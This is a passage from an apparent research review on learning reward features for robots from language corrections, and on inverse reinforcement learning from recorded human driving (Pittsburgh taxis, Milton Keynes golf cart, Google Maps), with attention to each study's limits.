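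Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the removing method, with a different task for each method. At every stage, they saw the robot's current path and a goal path in simulation, and tried to bring the current path closer to the goal path. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE for task performance (p = 0.035), understanding what they wanted (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Compared with the removing method, only the difference in understanding was significant (p = 0.031). Ratings for ease of use and collaboration didn't differ significantly.

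Participants supplied only the wording of the corrections. The researchers chose the preference for each task and later combined the corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real robot arm. With this data, FLEX learned the intended rewards by the end of the sequence. The study therefore shows that FLEX can learn from the wording of untrained people when the preference is conventional and they can see the goal path on a screen.

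### Objects nobody demonstrated

FLEX broadens a feature after a person corrects it, whereas *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) aims to handle new objects without further correction. A language model compares demonstrations with reference paths, such as the shortest one, and describes in one sentence the intent behind the difference. Given demonstrations of keeping a cup away from a laptop, it might write "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

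When the robot first encounters a phone, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to this intent. If the phone is relevant, the robot scores its path as though the phone were the laptop; otherwise, it treats the phone as a distraction. The reward of a new trajectory τ′ is R(f(τ′)), where f replaces new objects with familiar ones and R is the reward learned earlier by maximum entropy IRL, with its features and weights unchanged.

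The person's intent determines which objects count as similar. A robot that has learned to pack a paintbrush for an art class should also pack modelling clay. If it compares names, it may choose a toothbrush instead, and if it compares pictures, it may choose a broomstick. If the person wanted only painting supplies, the robot should leave out the clay too.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. GIFT picked the better of two movements more often than methods that matched objects by name, by appearance, or by asking a language model without giving it the intent. The gain over the next best method was 7 per cent in the two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and 20 per cent in packing a bag and filling a drawer, where the same objects could belong together for several reasons. On a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing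 the clay and storing a valuable phone over the alternatives.

The substitution carries over the weight along with the feature. The robot protects a cheap calculator exactly as much as a laptop, because nobody has demonstrated how much the calculator matters. FLEX's electronics feature has the same effect, since one weight covers every device. Amin and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT can't yet abstain when it is uncertain. Demonstrations with a single laptop fit both "avoid this laptop" and "avoid electronics", so the choice between them depends on the language model's assumptions.

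### Words about how much

People sometimes use corrections to say how much a feature matters, as well as which features matter. For example, an owner might say "Stay even further away from the laptop", which concerns the weight of a feature the robot already has. FLEX ignores the information about weight because it models corrections as carrying information only about which features matter.

QuickLAP, by Abi Nader and colleagues, uses words for both purposes and combines them with a physical push. For each feature i, a language model decides whether the comment concerns it, suggests a change μᵢ in its weight, and states how confident it is. Let ΔΦᵢ be the change in the feature count that the push caused. Maximising the probability of the weights under the model gives

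change in θᵢ = (ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ/σ_L²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_L²)

The variance σ_L² is small when the language model is confident, which pulls the result towards μᵢ. When confidence is low, the result depends almost entirely on the push. The variance σ_P² is close to zero for features that the comment doesn't concern, so their weights hardly move. If someone pushes the cup away from the laptop and happens to lift it, saying "Watch the laptop" keeps the robot from learning that they like the cup high.

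In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, QuickLAP reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70 per cent compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the two inputs. This suggests that the strict division discards useful information. QuickLAP also gives the language model more influence, since μᵢ is the model's estimate of how strongly the person feels.

### Unusual preferences

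The main objection to all these methods is that the robot may learn what most people want instead of what its owner wants. Suppose the owner uses an old tablet as a coaster. If the owner says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX would probably generalize to electronics, and the robot would keep the cup away from the tablet. The reward could represent the exception with a separate tablet feature whose weight offsets the one on electronics, but the language model would have to treat a tablet as a sensible place for coffee.

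The FLEX paper acknowledges that reliance on common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences, and Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE works only where the language model's expectations match the desired behaviour. The experiments don't measure how serious this problem is, because they used conventional preferences, most of which a language model could guess from the task alone: keeping coffee away from electronics, candles away from paper, and bowling balls away from glass.

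This objection applies less to Masked IRL. Its 242 preferences include odd ones, such as keeping the coffee close to the laptop, but these are stated in the instructions. The language model only has to match the words to the right numbers in the state, and the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. Masked IRL therefore suits an owner who can state an unusual preference better than a method that infers the reason behind a correction.

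Another remedy is for the robot to ask the person about their preferences. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of scenes in which a person behaved differently although the instruction was the same. A language model lists preferences that could explain the change and gives each a probability. If the entropy of these probabilities is above 1, the robot asks the person. In a study with 12 people, the tasks depended on personal preferences such as a favourite food. Robots that asked succeeded more often than robots that guessed, and participants found it easier to state a preference than to edit a list of features. These robots learned by imitation, so the study didn't test the effect on a learned reward.

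Asking helps only if the language model is uncertain when it could be wrong. If it gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.9 and two other explanations 0.05 each, the entropy is well below 1 and the robot doesn't ask, even if the owner avoids that laptop because it belongs to a colleague. Peng and colleagues note that text from the internet, which makes up most of the training data, doesn't represent human preferences around the world. The model may therefore make confident mistakes more often about people whose habits are rare in that text.

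### Words compared with traces

These experiments don't show whether an owner should describe a feature or trace it. FLEX was compared with other ways of using a language model, and GIFT with other ways of matching objects. ALGAE and Masked IRL were compared with baselines that learned from the raw state, though those for Masked IRL also received the instruction. None of the four papers includes FERL as a baseline, even though Bobu, who led the work on FERL, co-wrote the ALGAE, Masked IRL and GIFT papers.

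Words and traces probably suit different features. Words can pick out the laptop when a cup is next to it, and can convey that only open cups matter, if the robot's inputs include whether a cup is open. With traces, the owner doesn't have to name the feature and can show the distance at which their discomfort ends. In FLEX, the language model's code sets that distance. The example function in the model's prompt counts an object only when the gripper is within 0.4 units of it, and fitting the weights to demonstrations doesn't change that cutoff.

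## Evidence from recorded human driving

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose the preference or told participants which features to think about. Drivers on public roads choose routes for their own reasons, and GPS has recorded millions of these choices. With that many demonstrations, a network may not need anyone to teach it features. But nobody knows a driver's true reward, so researchers mostly test a learned reward by how well it predicts trips left out of the training data.

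### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model how drivers choose routes. They logged the positions of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles of driving. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted their models to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested them on the other 7,403.

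Each route had 22 feature counts: its miles by road type, by speed band and by number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. Because the researchers chose these features, the models only had to learn the weights. Each model then predicted a trip's route from its start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Routes with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log-probability |
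|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | none |
| Fork-by-fork model, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Fork-by-fork model, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | none |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

On average, the model matched nearly 80 per cent of a route's distance. Rawat and Rust describe this result as correctly predicting nearly 80 per cent of paths, but the model predicted only 53 per cent of routes correctly, even when up to a tenth of the distance could differ.

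Maximum entropy IRL did significantly better than the other models on every measure (p < 0.01). The models in the last four rows of the table all use the same 22 features, so the differences between their results come from how they fit weights and predict routes.

The fitted model also added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which Ziebart and colleagues say helps to penalise routes made of many short roads. The added time could also partly account for traffic lights, which weren't among the features. We can't determine which explanation is right from the model's predictive accuracy.

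### Asking the drivers what matters

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the same recordings with more features. They asked the drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. Accidents had the highest average rating (4.50), followed by construction (4.42), the time of day (4.31) and sporting events (4.27), and weather had the lowest (3.62). The researchers then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, based on traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. They also added copies of the road features that applied only at certain times, so that motorways could have a different weight in the rush hour.

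This is close to feature-first learning, since the drivers said what mattered and their trips determined the weights. But the paper describes no features for sporting events or weather, although the drivers had rated both as influences.

The researchers also gave each road segment its own feature to capture drivers' unobserved reasons for liking or avoiding it. A penalty on large weights kept these features from overfitting the training trips.

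The first test was to predict 55,725 decisions at junctions, given the destination. The model predicted 91.0 per cent correctly without the time and traffic features and 93.2 per cent with them, so adding them cut errors by about a quarter. The best model based on counts of earlier decisions at the same junction predicted 86.2 per cent correctly.

When predicting whole routes, the model matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, compared with 78.8 per cent in the earlier paper. Some of this improvement may come from training on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, rather than from the new features.

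The same model can also predict where a driver is going. Let Z(x→g) be the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from x to a destination g. For a driver who has gone from A to B, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | route from A to B) ∝ P(g) × Z(B→g) / Z(A→g)

The reward for the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels. A destination's relative probability then depends only on how likely it was beforehand and how much closer the driver has come to it, as measured by the change in log Z. Suppose log Z for the airport has risen from −6 to −4 since the start, while log Z for the city centre has fallen from −5 to −5.5. If the two were equally likely at the start, the airport is now e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as the city centre.

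The researchers tested the taxi model on 1,881 trips and compared it with Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers make efficient progress towards their destination. After a tenth of the trip, the best version of the taxi model was wrong by 6.7 kilometres on average and the best version of Predestination by 7.7. After 60 per cent, Predestination was slightly more accurate (4.5 against 4.7), but after 90 per cent, the taxi model was more accurate again (3.1 against 3.7).

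### Learning where a vehicle can drive

The taxi models used features from a road map. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) instead trained a deep maximum entropy network on laser scans. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes. The researchers extracted more than 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long, from over 120 kilometres of driving. The network received a grid of 25-centimetre cells around the vehicle and returned a cost for each cell.

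The researchers compared their learned cost function with the hand-made one already in use on their vehicles, which treats cells with a large variance in height as obstacles. On held-out trips, the best network gave the drivers' paths a higher probability than the hand-made function did, and the paths it generated were closer to the ones the drivers took.

Wulfmeier and colleagues note that "there is no ground-truth in costs", but every driven path must have been free of collisions. They therefore set the threshold for each cost map so that it rejected every artificial collision path, then measured how many driven paths it also rejected. The hand-made map rejected 44 per cent of the driven paths and the best network 21 per cent. Two other network designs rejected 47 and 100 per cent, so network design still mattered a great deal with 25,000 demonstrations.

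The network's advantage over the hand-made map was larger when one laser scanner was slightly misaligned. The hand-made map rejected 97 per cent of the driven paths, and the network rejected 53 per cent. An error of as little as one degree can make flat ground look like an obstacle, but the network could learn that these apparent obstacles were harmless because people had driven over them. A designer who didn't know about the misalignment would have had no reason to include a feature for it.

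These tests don't isolate the benefit of learned features, because the network's costs were fitted to the demonstrations and the hand-made costs were not. A linear maximum entropy model with hand-made features would have separated the effect of learning features from the effect of fitting costs, but the paper doesn't include one. The network's inputs were also partly processed. For each cell, it received the mean height, the variance in height and whether any scan could see the cell. The variance in height is the main quantity in the hand-made function.

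The hand-made cost map remained useful even with this much data. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, note that maximum entropy training gives feedback only around places the drivers or the planner visit. If nobody drives near a staircase, the network learns little about stairs. So they first trained the network to reproduce the hand-made map, which has a value for every cell, and then refined it with the demonstrations.

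This network's paths were closer to the drivers' paths than those of a network trained only on demonstrations (a distance of 0.182 against 0.218). It was also less likely to accept a path that led to a collision. In the paper's examples, it marked stairs as obstacles and slopes as passable, although the hand-made map can get both wrong. The initial training therefore helped even where the human rules were inaccurate, because the demonstrations could correct them.

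### Google Maps

The taxi and golf-cart studies are small compared with *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), which uses a road graph with 200 million states and 110 million training trips from a two-week period. The features include predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road type and surface condition.

Maximum entropy IRL is slow at this scale because it accounts for every route to the destination. Barnes and colleagues' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, includes all continuations for a fixed number of steps and then assumes the driver takes the best remaining route. With no step limit, it is the same as maximum entropy IRL. With a limit of ten steps, the method produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster.

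They compared several kinds of reward in nine cities and their surroundings. The table shows how often the best route under each reward exactly matched the one the person took. "Two-wheelers" are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters, and the number of parameters is for a worldwide model.

| Reward | Parameters | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | none fitted | 40.3% | 45.1% |
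| Travel time with hand-set penalties | none fitted | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear in the given features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on the given features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate number for each link in the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus the separate numbers | about 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the last reward matched 7.6 percentage points more routes than the hand-set penalties did. Fitting linear weights to the given features produced 2.8 points of this gain, the network added 0.7, and the separate numbers added 4.0. If the separate numbers are added first, they produce 6.5 points and the network adds only 1.0. The separate numbers can therefore explain much of what the features explain.

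The choice of algorithm mattered much less. With the largest reward, maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1 per cent of car routes, 0.2 percentage points less than the new method.

The worldwide car model raised exact matches from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent. Barnes and colleagues report this as a 15.9 per cent improvement, relative to the starting figure. Their 24.1 per cent improvement for two-wheelers is also relative and comes from the nine test areas.

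The results also depend on how we score a reward. The separate numbers alone reproduced more of the drivers' exact routes than the linear reward, but gave the recorded routes a much lower probability. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 26.7 for the separate numbers and 3.9 for the linear reward. Rewards on too large a scale could cause these low probabilities without changing the best route. Combining the separate numbers with the network reduced the average to 2.9.

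This study doesn't directly test given features against learned ones either. The network received the same features as the linear model, and training for both started from the hand-set penalties. The separate numbers aren't features in the usual sense, since each applies to only one link and gives no information about any other.

### Why a good prediction can have the wrong cause

In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for that link. The reward improved the recommended route by correcting the map error, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. Barnes and colleagues chose their examples from the links with the largest learned rewards, and the others also involve problems with the map data. They acknowledge that some learned rewards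 will not reflect what people really prefer.

The trips may reflect Google's advice as well as drivers' preferences. All of them came from people using the app's navigation mode, which suggests a route, and some drivers probably followed the suggestion without considering other routes.

An invented example shows how a reward can predict well and still be wrong. A local street takes 10 minutes and a main road takes 12, but drivers choose the main road on 80 per cent of trips because the street has speed bumps, which the map doesn't record. Suppose other trips have shown that each minute lowers the reward by 0.2. Fitting the drivers' choices then requires a penalty of log 4 + 0.4, or about 1.79, on the street, and the model wrongly assigns it to local streets in general. It still predicts the 80 per cent share correctly on held-out trips between the same two roads.

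If the city removes the bumps, drivers will take the street on about 60 per cent of trips, but the model will still predict 20 per cent. It will also wrongly penalise local streets elsewhere that have no bumps. Giving this street its own penalty would solve the second problem but not the first. Recording more trips with the bumps in place would only make the estimate of 1.79 more precise.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review research on route and activity choice in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. They warn that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors, unavailable routes and congestion. They argue that held-out trips test only prediction for the same people, roads and kinds of choices. Testing whether a model has recovered preferences requires an intervention, such as a new toll or a road closure, or data for which the true parameters are known. They found little evidence of this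 kind in transport research.

Economists model unobserved factors as independent random shocks, which can't represent the speed bumps because those affect the same street every day. Rawat and Rust call the independence assumption restrictive and say researchers make it to keep computation manageable. Methods that allow persistent shocks exist, but they still require a lot of computation.

Economists also often assume they know the reward of one action in each state, which removes the remaining ambiguity. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, a model can fit behaviour perfectly while its rewards and its forecasts under new conditions are wrong.

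Recent work uses both given and learned features. *HAD-Gen*, a 2025 model of driving behaviour, uses maximum entropy IRL to fit a weighted sum of given features. According to *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025), some researchers have used such weights to interpret how people choose departure times and cross roads, while others have turned to neural networks for larger problems. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) notes that, for most learned models of route choice, researchers don't try to interpret the results as the costs that drivers perceive. Linear weights are easier to interpret as preferences than neural networks are, but the penalty on local streets shows that this interpretation can be just as misleading.

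### When plentiful data can replace teaching

An average car trip in the Google data covers about 100 road segments, so 110 million trips would provide roughly 30 observations for each of the 360 million parameters. The raw-state network in the FERL experiments had about 20,000 parameters and was trained on at most ten demonstrations of 61 states each, or about one state for every 33 parameters. Google therefore had about a thousand times as much data per parameter, although much of it came from busy roads.

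This dataset is large enough for the model to learn about the Nottingham gate from the people who drive through it, without being taught. Listing every such oddity by hand would be impractical. There is therefore little reason to teach the model features when the aim is to predict what people will do on the same roads under the same conditions.

The case for using road features, instead of learning a separate reward value for each road, is stronger for roads that few people have used and for conditions that have changed since the recordings. Barnes and colleagues rejected training in a small region and using the result worldwide, partly because the separate values can't transfer to other roads. A feature for speed bumps could be used on a new street, and would help predict more accurately what happens when the city removes the bumps.

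Researchers can also learn little about an unusual individual from other people's data, even when it is plentiful. In a survey reported in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 21 students chose their preferred routes for familiar trips under six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. For one trip, no more than eight students preferred the same route under any condition, and only six students kept to one route under all six conditions. Ziebart and colleagues nevertheless fitted one set of weights to all 25 taxi drivers, and Google's model learns one reward for each region.

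Barnes and colleagues suggest personalising the rewards with a hierarchical model, in which each driver's reward would start from a shared one and change as that driver's trips accumulate. The model would then need fewer trips to learn common preferences. To learn a rare one, such as avoiding a street because a former employer's office is there, it would still need either that driver's own trips or an explanation from the driver.
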